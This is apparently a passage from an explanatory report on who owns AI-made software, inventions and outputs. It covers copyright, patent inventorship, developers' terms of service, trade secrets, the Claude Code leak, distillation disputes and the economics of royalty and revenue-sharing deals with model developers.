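Suppose a software developer employed by the firm in the earlier examples builds a 10,000-line program. An agent writes 9,000 lines from the developer's prompts. The developer writes the other 1,000 and decides how the parts of the program fit together.

The firm owns the developer's own lines. Under the rule on work made for hire, an employer owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs, without a separate agreement. A freelancer usually keeps the copyright in a program until they sign it over, even if the client paid for all the work.

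The work-made-for-hire rule doesn't give the firm a copyright in the lines the agent wrote. Thaler argued that his machine worked for him, but the district court answered that an employer can take over only a copyright that exists, and the machine never had one. The model developer can't claim a copyright in the lines on this basis either, even if its terms of service govern how customers use them.

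| Part of the program | Who holds the copyright | What a rival with a lawful copy may do |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 lines the developer wrote | The firm | Use the ideas but not the code |
| The 9,000 lines the agent wrote | Probably nobody | Copy the code |
| The way the parts fit together | The firm, if the developer's choices were creative | Take single parts that the agent wrote, but not the whole arrangement |
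| What the program does | Nobody, unless there is a patent | Write another program that does it |

The percentage of code an agent typed can be a misleading measure of how much the firm owns. If the developer had written the whole program by hand and then asked the agent to translate it into another programming language, the agent would have typed every line of the new version. Much of the developer's expression might still be recognisable in it, and the firm would own that part.

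A rival would also find the agent's 9,000 lines harder to use than the table suggests. It would first need a copy, which is hard to get if the program runs only on the firm's computers. The code may not show who wrote which line, so a rival that copies too much could infringe the firm's copyright. Some of the agent's lines may reproduce someone else's code. According to the Congressional Research Service, the owner of that code can sue if the AI program copied it and produced something substantially similar, and may be able to use the training data as evidence of copying. An output that only borrows an author's general style does not give the author a copyright claim.

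To sue for copyright infringement, the firm has to register the program and exclude the part the agent wrote, so it needs records of who wrote what.

But even full copyright would protect this program only weakly. A rival could still build its own version for about $12,000 in tokens and staff time, far less than the $113,700 the program is worth. Copyright was a bigger obstacle when a rival had to pay a programmer $40,000 and wait months. AI has thus made copyright in ordinary business software less valuable, whoever owns it. Songs and novels are different, because customers want a particular work rather than any that does the same job.

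### Patents and the inventor's idea

Because a patent covers what an invention does, it could stop the rival from writing its own version. Patents on business software are hard to get, though. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer isn't enough to get a patent, and a program that automates paperwork would probably fail that test. Drugs, materials and enzymes are better candidates.

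Thaler also applied for patents on inventions that he credited to an AI system. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that only a human can be an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains how the office applies this rule to people who use AI.

Under the USPTO's guidance, inventorship depends on conception, the moment when an inventor has a complete and workable invention in mind. The inventor needs "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", clear enough for someone with ordinary skill to carry it out without much further research. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The 2024 version judged the contribution of a person using AI by a test that courts had developed for human co-inventors. The USPTO withdrew that version in November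 2025, reasoning that an AI system isn't a person and so can't be a co-inventor. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database.

A lab that uses AI could easily end up with an invention it can't patent. *The Hidden Trap in AI Innovation* (Kim and Block, 2026) describes an automated platform that proposes experiments, runs them, reads the results and tries again until it finds a mutation that makes an enzyme twenty times as active. The staff had a goal, but the platform found the solution. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *When AI Is the Inventor, the Patent Problem Starts Before Filing*, nobody can validly patent the mutation if no human conceived it. Naming a scientist who didn't conceive it as the inventor leaves the patent open to challenge.

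The guidance leaves a hard case unresolved. Suppose a scientist reads the platform's result, understands why the mutation works and can describe it exactly. The scientist now has the complete invention in mind, and inventors may use the ideas of others. But if a colleague had supplied the finished mutation, the colleague would be the inventor, not the scientist. When an AI system supplies it, there is no colleague to name as the inventor. Another article from the same firm, Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, says the guidance "obscures rather than resolves" this problem. It proposes that Congress let the owners of inventions apply for patents without naming any inventor.

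The USPTO normally presumes that an application names the right inventors. A mistake may therefore go unnoticed until a competitor challenges the patent in court. Competitors have the strongest reason to do that when the patent is valuable.

The people who built the AI system might also have a claim. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* raises the question of when a drug company must name as an inventor someone who trained the model. Human co-inventors must each contribute significantly to the particular invention, so the engineers behind a general chatbot almost certainly wouldn't qualify, but someone who trained a model to design molecules for one target might. This could greatly affect who profits, because patent law has no equivalent of copyright's work-made-for-hire rule. The inventor owns the invention at first, and employers obtain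 it through their employment contracts. A model developer whose engineer was a co-inventor could therefore become a co-owner, and in the United States each co-owner may use or license a patent without paying the others unless they have agreed otherwise.

AI could also make inventions harder to patent by adding to public knowledge. An invention can't be patented if it isn't new, or if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field who knew everything public. If a company had its agents publish a million molecules with workable instructions for making them, nobody could later patent those molecules. The list might also make similar molecules obvious, but it would be weaker evidence against patenting those, because a long list gives a chemist little reason to pick one entry and expect it to work.

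The standard of ordinary skill may also rise. If any chemist could get the same molecule by asking a widely available model, a court might well call it obvious. The USPTO asked for public comments on both effects in 2024. Under American patent law, the way an invention was made doesn't count against it, so an invention isn't obvious simply because AI helped to make it.

### Rules in other countries

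Many countries require a human author for copyright but disagree about how much the human must do. The comparisons in this part come from the U.S. Copyright Office and describe the law as of January 2025.

Britain was the main exception. Its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author for 50 years after they are made. The legal author is whoever makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". For the program above, that could be the developer who wrote the prompts, or perhaps the company that trained the model. No court had settled how the rule applies to AI. The government consulted on changing it in 2021 and decided to keep it for the time being, partly because it was unclear whether removing it would help or hurt innovation. It opened another consultation in December 2024. Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar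 rules.

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in *Li v. Liu* that a man who had made an image with the AI model Stable Diffusion was the image's author. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the results, which the court took as evidence of his intellectual effort and personal expression. The American Copyright Office would probably have decided that the same process left the result to chance. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

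Japan's 2024 guidelines take account of how detailed the prompts are, how many attempts the user makes, the user's choice among the results, and any later editing. Most EU member states said in 2024 that AI output could qualify for copyright only if the human input was significant, and that no new right was needed. South Korea's position was close to the American one.

A company could therefore own the copyright in an image in China but be unable to stop anyone from copying it in the United States. Patent applicants can face a similar problem. An inventor who files abroad first can normally use that filing date in a later American application, but the USPTO won't accept the date if the foreign application named an AI tool as the only inventor.

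### What uncertain ownership does to prices

Buyers of a patent or a program pay partly for the right to stop others from copying or using it, so they should pay less if they can't be sure that the right exists. Atamewan makes this case for patents in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (2026) and argues that valuations should treat uncertainty about who invented something as a separate risk.

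A made-up drug shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an AI system has proposed a molecule and a company still has to spend $300 million on trials. The expected present value of sales is $500 million if the patent holds, but $100 million if the patent fails and copies appear at once. All the figures allow for the chance that the trials fail.

If a drug would bring in $500 million with a valid patent and $100 million without one, and its trials cost $300 million, a company that is 90% sure of its patent expects sales of 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 100 = $460 million, which makes the project worth $160 million. At 60%, expected sales fall to $340 million and the project is worth $40 million. At 50% it is worth nothing, and below that the company won't run the trials, even though the molecule is the same. In practice the loss from an uncertain patent would usually be smaller, because American regulators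 keep copies of new drugs off the market for some years even without a patent.

The value of the paperwork program depends much less on ownership, because it would keep saving the firm money even if nobody owned the code. Ownership matters mainly if the firm wants to sell the program or keep rivals from having it. Uncertain ownership should therefore lower the price of assets made for sale or licence much more than the value of those a firm uses itself.

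Evidence on actual discounts is scarce, partly because firms seldom sell the programs and data they make for their own use. Most of it is testimony. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which both sell AI coding tools, told the U.S. Copyright Office that uncertainty about protection makes works made with AI tools less commercially viable and means fewer people will adopt the tools. Other commenters worried that authors would not know whether they could license their work. These comments show that companies see a risk, but not how much less buyers pay. Kim and Block are right, though, that much of the risk to a patent comes from missing proof of what a human invented. Keeping dated notes of what each scientist thought of and when costs little compared with a drug trial, so many companies can reduce the discount before they sell.

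### Whether unprotected output is a loss

Some people who commented to the U.S. Copyright Office applied the usual cost-recovery argument for copyright to work made by AI, saying that protection would encourage people to make more works and so benefit the public. One warned that without protection, creators would move to countries with friendlier rules, and American artists would still have to compete with large amounts of cheap foreign AI content.

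Opponents replied that a machine needs no incentive to work. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, said that the hope of copyright in outputs drives little or no innovation in generative AI. The Copyright Office agreed that developers already have enough incentives, including patents, copyright and secrecy for their own software.

That answer covers the companies that make models, but the copyright in a program would usually go to the deployer, who pays for the tokens and the testing. A group of law professors argued that making works with AI costs so little that producers can compete with imitators without legal protection.

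They are probably right about the $2,000 program. A year's head start more than repays the cost, including staff time, so the firm would build it without any protection. If a hundred other firms could then copy the code instead of each spending $12,000, they would save $1.2 million in total. Copyright would block that saving even though the firm didn't need it to build the program.

Expensive projects may need copyright protection to go ahead. Suppose a software company must spend $500,000 on tokens, testing and security checks to build a program for sale, and expects to earn $300,000 before free copies appear. Without protection, it won't build the program. If copyright would raise its income to $2 million, it will go ahead, though it needed only another $200,000 to break even. The remaining $1.5 million is economic rent, and the higher prices that produce it will keep some customers away.

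A shorter or narrower right could reduce that rent while still covering the cost. Some commenters proposed a special right for AI output, like the one Congress created for computer chip layouts in 1984. The U.S. Copyright Office wasn't persuaded that new protection was necessary, and it was concerned that protected AI output would crowd out human authors. Universal Music Group told the Office that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute what human musicians earn from streaming. People made those tracks without any assurance of copyright in them, which suggests that cheap music doesn't need protection to get made and that denying protection won't prevent the crowding.

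The public may not get to use an invention that can't be patented, because a company whose AI system finds one has a reason to keep it secret. A patent holder has to publish how the invention works, and everyone may use it once the patent expires. Sterne Kessler's proposal to drop the requirement to name an inventor is meant to preserve the incentive to publish. It would also let a company with many research agents collect patents on inventions that cost it very little to make, and the public would pay higher prices as a result for up to 20 years. The proposal is therefore easiest to justify for inventions such as drugs, where finding the molecule may be cheap but showing that it works is expensive.

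## Contracts, secrecy and copying

A firm that can't copyright or patent what its AI produced can still try to keep rivals from using it, either by having the people it deals with agree by contract not to copy it or by keeping it secret. The first contract that matters is usually the one the firm accepts from the model developer.

### Who owns the output under the developers' terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish standard terms for business customers. The table compares a 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which apply when a customer's own software calls Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's promise about infringement claims over output is in its separate *Service terms* (2026).

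| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of output | Customer owns it, and OpenAI assigns its own rights, "if any" | Customer owns it, and Anthropic assigns its own rights, "if any" | Google claims no ownership |
| Competing uses | No using output to develop competing models | No building competing products or services, including models | No developing competing models |
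| Training on customers' material | Only if the customer agrees | No | Not on paid use |
| Infringement claims over output | Covered, with exceptions | Covered, with exceptions | No promise in these terms |

The words "if any" mean that the customer receives only the rights the AI company holds. American law requires a human author, so the assignment probably transfers nothing for the 9,000 agent-written lines in the earlier example. In Britain, if courts decided that the company that trained the model was the output's legal author, that company's copyright would pass to the customer.

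Anthropic assigns its rights in outputs to a customer only if the customer complies with the rest of the terms, so a customer that breaks another clause may never have received those rights.

A customer who owns an AI system's output may not be the only one to receive it. OpenAI warns that other users may get similar content, which the first customer doesn't own, and Google reserves the right to generate the same content for others. A firm could own its program and still have no grounds to object if the same model generates a nearly identical one for a rival. OpenAI also warns that code from its tools may be subject to other people's licences.

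Anthropic's ban on competing uses is the widest of the three. It poses little risk to the firm with the paperwork program, but it might affect a software company that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to build products for sale. If Anthropic later launched a similar product, the company could breach the literal terms of the ban by using Claude to improve its own. OpenAI and Google restrict only competing models. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older document, also allowed customers to train models that sort or classify data, provided they kept them in-house.

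Standard terms give customers little security about future prices. Unless the customer has negotiated something else, Anthropic can change its published rates on 30 days' notice and OpenAI on 14. Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A firm is open to the hold-up that Hart described if its program calls the model every time it runs, but not if the program runs without the model.

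### What developers may learn from their customers

In the earlier example, the firm's own records were among the few things a rival couldn't buy. To use AI on them, the firm has to send them to a developer, and the developer's right to learn from them depends largely on which service the firm uses.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' material, unless, in OpenAI's case, the customer agrees to it. For individuals, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow training on both prompts and answers unless the user opts out. Anthropic still trains on conversations that opted-out users have rated, or that it has flagged for safety review. Google uses material from the unpaid Gemini API, but not the paid one, to improve its products. Human reviewers may read the unpaid material, and Google tells users of the unpaid service not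 to send anything confidential. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, Google applies the paid rules to unpaid use as well.

Smaller providers often claim more. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined terms collected from 86 AI products between January and May 2025. Most of the products came from a list of the most visited AI websites, and the study left out cloud infrastructure and services that rely on private contracts. The terms of 73 products give the provider a non-exclusive licence to whatever the user submits. Of these licences, 33 are perpetual, 38 are irrevocable, and 52 let the provider pass its rights on to others. Providers commonly take similar licences to outputs.

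A user who grants a non-exclusive licence remains the owner. But a designer who has uploaded a drawing under such a licence may be unable to promise a buyer exclusive use of it, which lowers what the buyer will pay.

Some of this material has more lasting value to the developer than to the customer. According to *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, AI companies gain a lasting lead mainly from what their systems learn in training and use, and that learning fits badly into existing categories of intellectual property. A customer who corrects a model's mistakes on a free service may therefore improve an asset that belongs to the developer and receive only the free service in return.

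### When the output belongs to someone else

Anthropic promises to defend its paying business customers if they are sued because an output copies someone else's work, and to pay what a court awards. OpenAI makes a similar promise to customers who use its API or the enterprise versions of ChatGPT. Google Cloud promises to cover claims over both training data and output for a published list of services, which includes Gemini models bought through its Vertex AI platform. Google's Gemini API terms include no such promise, so two firms can use the same model with different legal protection.

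The exceptions matter a lot for software. OpenAI's cover doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with products from anyone else. Nearly all code in a working program is altered or joined to other code, so a literal reading would leave little covered. Anthropic's exception is narrower because it excludes a claim only to the extent that the claim arises from the change or combination. If the model copied a passage from someone's program and the customer then edited the lines around it, Anthropic should still have to defend the claim.

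Under the copyright rules, a developer who rewrites an agent's code has a better claim to own the result. But under OpenAI's exception, the rewriting may remove the firm's protection if the original code turns out to be copied.

Anthropic also excludes claims over a patented invention contained in an output. If Claude suggests another company's patented method of making an enzyme, the customer has to deal with the patent holder alone.

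Ordinary users get no such protection. Under nearly all the terms Newman and Sawicki studied, a user who unknowingly infringes a copyright may have to compensate the provider. Providers may rarely enforce these clauses, since suing customers is bad for business, but an individual who sells AI-made work still bears a risk that a large company can pass to the developer.

### Contracts bind only the people who agreed to them

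Unlike copyright, which applies to everyone, a contract binds only the people who accepted it. Suppose the firm licenses its paperwork program to another company, which promises not to share it, and one of that company's employees posts the code online. The firm can sue the company for breaking its promise, but it has no contract with a stranger who downloads the code, and probably no copyright in most of the lines.

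*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) points out that model developers' bans on building competing models bind only those who agree to them. Paid data labelers paste model outputs into datasets without saying so, and researchers publish large collections of outputs. A company that trains a rival model on such a dataset has made no promise to the developer whose model wrote the text. The developer might sue the person who shared the outputs, but customers are generally free to share them. Anthropic's commercial terms partly close this gap by barring customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to build a competing model.

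Henderson and Lemley also doubt that the bans would hold up against people who did accept them. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, and most large developers now meet that standard or come close to it. The harder question is whether a company can use a contract to control the copying of something it doesn't own. State law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright.

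The closest precedent is a case brought by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, but it argued that Google had broken its terms of use by copying them from the site. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the Copyright Act barred the claim because Genius was in effect trying to control copying. A developer is in a very similar position if it forbids customers to train on output that the developer doesn't own.

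Other courts might decide differently. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit upheld a contract that barred commercial use of a database, although copyright law gave no equivalent right. Some courts still follow that approach and could uphold a ban on competing models. The customer could also challenge the ban under competition law, because judges are more suspicious of a seller who requires customers to promise not to compete than of one who simply refuses to deal.

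When Henderson and Lemley wrote their paper, no developer had sued for money or an injunction over these terms, and the only penalties had been suspended accounts. Their argument is strongest for standard terms posted on a website. They acknowledge that judges might treat a traditional signed contract differently, so a large customer that negotiated its agreement would have less reason to rely on preemption.

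A developer that won its case could still collect little. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, neither side can recover lost profits from the other, and damages can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A rival that spent $1 million on tokens to copy Claude would owe at most $1 million. However, Anthropic could seek a court order to stop the copying, and a court might refuse to apply the limit to deliberate wrongdoing. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets OpenAI claim lost profits from a customer that trained a competing model, but caps total damages in the same way unless the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

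### Trade secrets

A major advantage of secrecy for AI-made work is that nobody has to prove a person created it. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects business, scientific and technical information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner, meaning whoever lawfully holds the information, must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. All 10,000 lines of the paperwork program could qualify, whether a developer or an agent wrote them, and so could the prompts and the records of failed attempts. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

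The Act doesn't list reasonable measures. Courts look for measures such as passwords, access limited to staff who need it, and confidentiality agreements with employees and suppliers. Perfect secrecy isn't necessary. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had given drawings of its spare parts to outside suppliers under confidentiality agreements, and many copies were in circulation. The appeals court refused to hold that the company had obviously been careless, because tighter control would have cost money and slowed its work. For a program that cost $2,000, restricted access and a confidentiality clause in staff contracts may well be enough.

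A firm doesn't necessarily lose trade secret protection by sending its secrets to an AI provider. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat business customers' prompts and outputs as confidential information that they have to protect. An employee who pastes secret code into a free service, where human reviewers may read it, weakens the firm's claim that it took reasonable care to keep the code secret.

Under trade secret law, people who never signed an agreement can also be liable if they use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone betrayed a confidence to reveal it. That would help the firm whose code was posted by a licensee's employee, if the firm acted before the code became widely known.

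Trade secret law allows a rival to discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. Henderson and Lemley note that courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering when trade secret law allows it.

Both routes get easier when rivals have access to the same models. A competitor that describes the same paperwork problem to the same model and gets similar code has done nothing wrong, and once enough competitors have done this, the code is no longer secret. A firm has a better chance of keeping a secret that depends on data only it holds, such as a pricing formula fitted to ten years of its own sales.

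### The Claude Code leak

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had to rely on these protections itself. Claude Code, its coding agent, runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to Claude models on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic distributes the program in a compressed form that a computer can run but people can't easily read. On 31 March it released an update that by mistake included a source map, a debugging file that can turn compressed code back into the original. Anyone who downloaded the update could recover about 512,000 lines of source code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. The leak did not include the Claude models.

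Copies soon appeared on GitHub, and Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Websites that promptly remove material after such a notice avoid liability for their users' infringement, so they usually comply without investigating who is right. GitHub blocked about 8,100 repositories, or project folders. Many were copies of a repository unrelated to the leak, which Anthropic had itself made public. After complaints, Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and its 96 copies.

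Nobody has settled whether Anthropic owned the copyright it relied on. The sender of a takedown notice must declare, under penalty of perjury, that it acts for the copyright owner. Anthropic's staff had said publicly that Claude wrote most of Claude Code, so under the human authorship rule, much of the leaked code may have no copyright owner.

Anthropic probably still owned some copyright in the program, because its engineers designed it and decided how its parts fit together, and they may have written or substantially edited some of the code. Posting the entire program probably infringed that copyright, but someone who reused one file that Claude had written would have a better defence. A user who thinks a takedown notice is wrong can send the website a counter-notice, and the site then restores the material unless the complainant sues within about two weeks. If Anthropic had sued, it would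 have had to show which parts of the code people wrote.

Contract and trade secret law also gave Anthropic little protection. Strangers who downloaded the code from GitHub had no agreement with Anthropic about it. Trade secret law can cover information that people obtain by accident, but it helps little once the information has spread across the internet.

The leak of 512,000 lines probably cost Anthropic much less than its size suggests, because Claude Code brings in money mainly by generating paid use of Claude, and a copy of the program doesn't include the model. In Teece's terms, Anthropic lost control of the part that was easy to imitate but kept the complementary asset, the model. A similar leak would have done far more harm to a company that sold only a program.

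### Rewriting a program from its behaviour

Programmers also used AI to rewrite the leaked code in other programming languages. A direct translation infringes whatever copyright the original has. To prove that they wrote new code, companies have long used a method called the clean room. One team studies the original program and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. Henderson and Lemley add that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) protects people who reverse-engineer a program to write compatible software.

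The clean room used to be expensive because it needed two teams of programmers. Agents can now do most of the work of both teams. In February 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that one engineer had used AI to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, in about a week for roughly $1,100 in tokens. Cloudflare described the result as experimental. The project was easier than most because Next.js is open source and has many public tests, which the AI could use to check its work. A rival rebuilding the private paperwork program would have to write its own tests by watching the program run, and might not see how it handles rare cases.

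AI also makes it harder to prove that a rewrite was done in a clean room, since the model may have read the original code during training. This problem came up in March 2026 over chardet, a widely used open-source library that detects a text file's character encoding. Its licence required anyone who distributed a modified version to keep it under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, the library's longtime maintainer, used Claude to write a new version from scratch and released it under a licence with almost no conditions. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because he knew the old code well and this was not a clean-room rewrite. Blanchard replied that he had told the model not to use the old code, and that a software comparison had found almost no similarity between the two versions.

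Blanchard's measurement is good evidence that the new version doesn't copy the old text, and text is most of what copyright protects. It is weaker evidence about structure, which copyright can also cover. If Pilgrim is right, companies can't escape an open-source licence simply by running the code through a model. If Blanchard is right, licences that require people to share their changes would be much weaker, because anyone could avoid the conditions for the price of a small token bill. Blanchard may also hold no copyright in the new version to license if a model wrote nearly all of it.

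### Distillation

Competitors can imitate an AI model without access to its parameters, through a technique called distillation. They send the model a large number of varied questions, record the answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and the technique is controversial only when the two models belong to different companies.

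Developers have for years accused one another of training on the output of rivals' models. According to Henderson and Lemley, a 2023 news report alleged that a prominent researcher had left Google because it was training on output from OpenAI's GPT-4. Google denied training its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT's data, and the researcher rejoined the company soon afterwards. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied training their R1 model on reasoning examples from OpenAI, but accepted that the web pages they had used might include text written by OpenAI's models.

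In February 2026, Anthropic made the more detailed accusation that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $800,000, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. The three companies would still have had to pay for their own training, and they could not have learned everything Anthropic knows from Claude's answers alone.

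The usual reply, which Henderson and Lemley also make, is that developers want to forbid others from doing what they did themselves. Developers trained their models on billions of web pages, generally without permission, and defended this in court as fair use. They may also have ignored some websites' terms of service. Henderson and Lemley think training a new model on an existing model's answers is the same kind of transformative use, and that a rule protecting only the developers would be one-sided.

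The comparison is fair on copyright, but it doesn't excuse false accounts. Reading a public web page involves no promise to anyone, while a company that opens an account under a false name to get around a ban deceives the seller. Anthropic also argued that distilled models may lack the original model's safeguards, a danger that exists whether or not the developer owns that model's outputs.

Lawsuits are a poor remedy when the accused company is in another country and the contract limits damages to past fees. Developers therefore depend mainly on closing suspicious accounts, limiting how fast customers can send requests, and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures slow distillers, but anyone who can buy a model's answers can still learn something from them. When a distiller then releases its model with open weights, the original developer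 faces more pressure to lower its prices.

### How long an AI-made asset keeps earning

An AI-made program can stay useful for five years but earn a rent for only a few months, because the rent ends when a rival offers something just as good. The program stays useful until the work around it changes.

Suppose a software company's product brings in $50,000 a month above running costs until a rival copies it and competition lowers the price to cost. Before AI, the product cost $600,000 to build and a rival needed two years to match it. Ignoring interest, the company earned $1.2 million and kept $600,000 after recovering the building cost. With AI, the product costs $60,000 to build and a rival needs two months. The company now earns $100,000 and keeps $40,000. The product is still worth building, but most of the rent now goes to customers, who get the low price 22 months sooner.

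The result is worse when AI cuts the cost of copying more than the cost of creating. If $400,000 of the original $600,000 went on security testing that AI doesn't make cheaper, and a rival could rely on that testing for free, the company would spend more than $400,000 to earn $100,000, so it wouldn't start. If each rival had to pay for its own testing, far fewer would enter and the company might still recover its costs.

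Copying shortens the earning life of some assets much more than others. A program sold to thousands of customers is vulnerable to copying because any of them can show a rival what it does. Running it on the firm's own servers hides the code but not the behaviour, and an AI agent may need only the behaviour to reproduce the program. Programs that depend on private data are harder to match. For example, a rival could watch a delivery company's software choose routes for a month without learning which customers are usually out on Fridays.

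## Royalties, equity stakes and in-house discovery by model developers

Under the standard terms, a customer owns whatever the model returns and the developer keeps only its fee. The fee for the paperwork program would have been $2,000 even if the program had saved ten times as much. Developers have been looking for ways to earn more when the result is worth more, either by sharing in what customers make or by making valuable things themselves.

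### OpenAI's proposals

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, predicted new ways of charging as AI moves into scientific research, drug discovery, energy and financial modelling in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026). "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created," she wrote. Under outcome-based pricing, a customer pays for what the work achieves rather than for the number of tokens used. According to the news site The Information, Friar told a panel in Davos that OpenAI could, for instance, take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology.

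Some reports took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of anything its users discovered. Kevin Weil, a researcher at the company, denied it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, Weil said that large organisations had shown interest in such partnerships, but that OpenAI wasn't making these deals yet and would tailor any agreement to the company involved.

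On 3 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI could cover the cost of a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" on the discoveries. He also said that OpenAI had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a drug royalty since. The 61 public documents Peterson collected on financing, ventures and scientific collaborations up to 6 October 2026 show no royalty for either company. Peterson didn't specifically search for routine partnership agreements, though, and companies seldom publish payment terms. Drug companies have meanwhile become important customers. Anthropic said in its share-sale prospectus that it works with nine of the ten largest drug groups, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions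 in IPO doc* (2026). The Danish drugmaker Novo is adopting Claude Science, Anthropic's research tool, as Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*.

### What a drug royalty is worth

Suppose a drug company spends $5 million on tokens to find a molecule, which becomes a drug with sales of $1 billion a year for ten years. A 2% royalty would pay the developer $20 million a year. At 10% interest, those payments are worth about $123 million when sales begin, nearly 25 times the token bill. But most candidates fail. If one in ten succeeds, the royalty is worth an average of about $12 million per candidate.

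That is still more than twice the token bill, but it does not account for the wait before sales begin. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, says a finished candidate takes about twelve years to reach approval and 8% of candidates succeed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Based on those figures, the royalty is worth about $3.1 million on the day the company has its candidate, which is less than the $5 million it replaces.

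Narasimhan thinks AI could cut the twelve years to seven or eight and might double the success rate to 16%. At seven years and 16%, the royalty is worth about $10.1 million. Its value therefore depends less on how quickly a model finds molecules than on what happens afterwards. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that AI does little to shorten the work of proving that a medicine is safe and effective in patients. Narasimhan also expects animal tests and human trials to take almost as long as they do now, with most of the time saved through faster handling of information and operations.

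A drug company that pays for tokens loses $5 million whenever a candidate fails and keeps the whole gain when one succeeds. In the deal Altman described, the drug company pays nothing for tokens, and the developer bears their cost when a candidate fails. A developer can spread this risk across many deals. If one candidate in ten succeeds, it has about a 12% chance of earning nothing from 20 deals and about a 0.5% chance from 50. But 50 deals would require it to supply $250 million of tokens for free, perhaps a decade before the first royalty.

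A drug company with cash and a choice of models can buy tokens outright, so it will agree to pay a model developer a royalty on its sales only if it expects the royalty to cost less or wants the developer to carry the risk. Start-ups that can't pay in advance are more likely to agree. A developer with no close rival could demand a royalty from any customer. It would not need to find out what each customer's project was worth, as it would when setting a token price, because customers with more successful drugs would automatically pay more.

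Both sides also have to be able to measure the outcome. Drug companies already report their sales, but the paperwork program has none, and its savings depend on what the firm would otherwise have spent. A 10% share of those savings would have a present value of about $11,400, more than five times the token bill, but the developer would have to trust the firm to report the savings honestly.

### Free access for a share of revenue

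*Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) proposes a similar bargain for ordinary applications. A model developer would give deployers free use of its models and take perhaps 20–30% of what their applications earn. Each application would have to collect payments through the developer's system, so the developer could see the sales. The proposal is meant especially for deployers in poorer countries who can't afford tokens before they have customers.

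The drawback is that a deployer who keeps less of the revenue has less reason to improve the application. Tchuente Mondjo illustrates this with a small model. The application's revenue equals the deployer's effort, e, and that effort costs the deployer e²/2. Each unit of effort also brings one unit of requests, which costs the developer c to serve. If the developer takes a share α of revenue, the deployer's profit is

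(1 − α) × e − e²/2,

which is highest when e = 1 − α. The developer then earns (1 − α) × (α − c), which is highest when α = (1 + c)/2.

If the developer's costs are 20% of revenue (c = 0.2), its most profitable share is 60%, at least twice what Tchuente Mondjo suggests. At that share, the deployer puts in 40% as much effort as it would if it kept all the revenue. A 20% share would just cover the developer's costs and double the deployer's effort. A developer would probably accept 20–30% only if competition forced it to.

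In this example a revenue share has the same effect as a token price, because requests rise in step with revenue. A fee of 60 cents on each request that brings in a dollar would produce the same effort and the same profits. With a revenue share, the deployer needs no money at the start and owes nothing if the application fails. But because tokens are free, it has no reason to use them sparingly. It would use $100 of computing to bring in another $10 of sales, since it keeps part of the $10 and the developer pays the $100.

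### What the companies' valuations require

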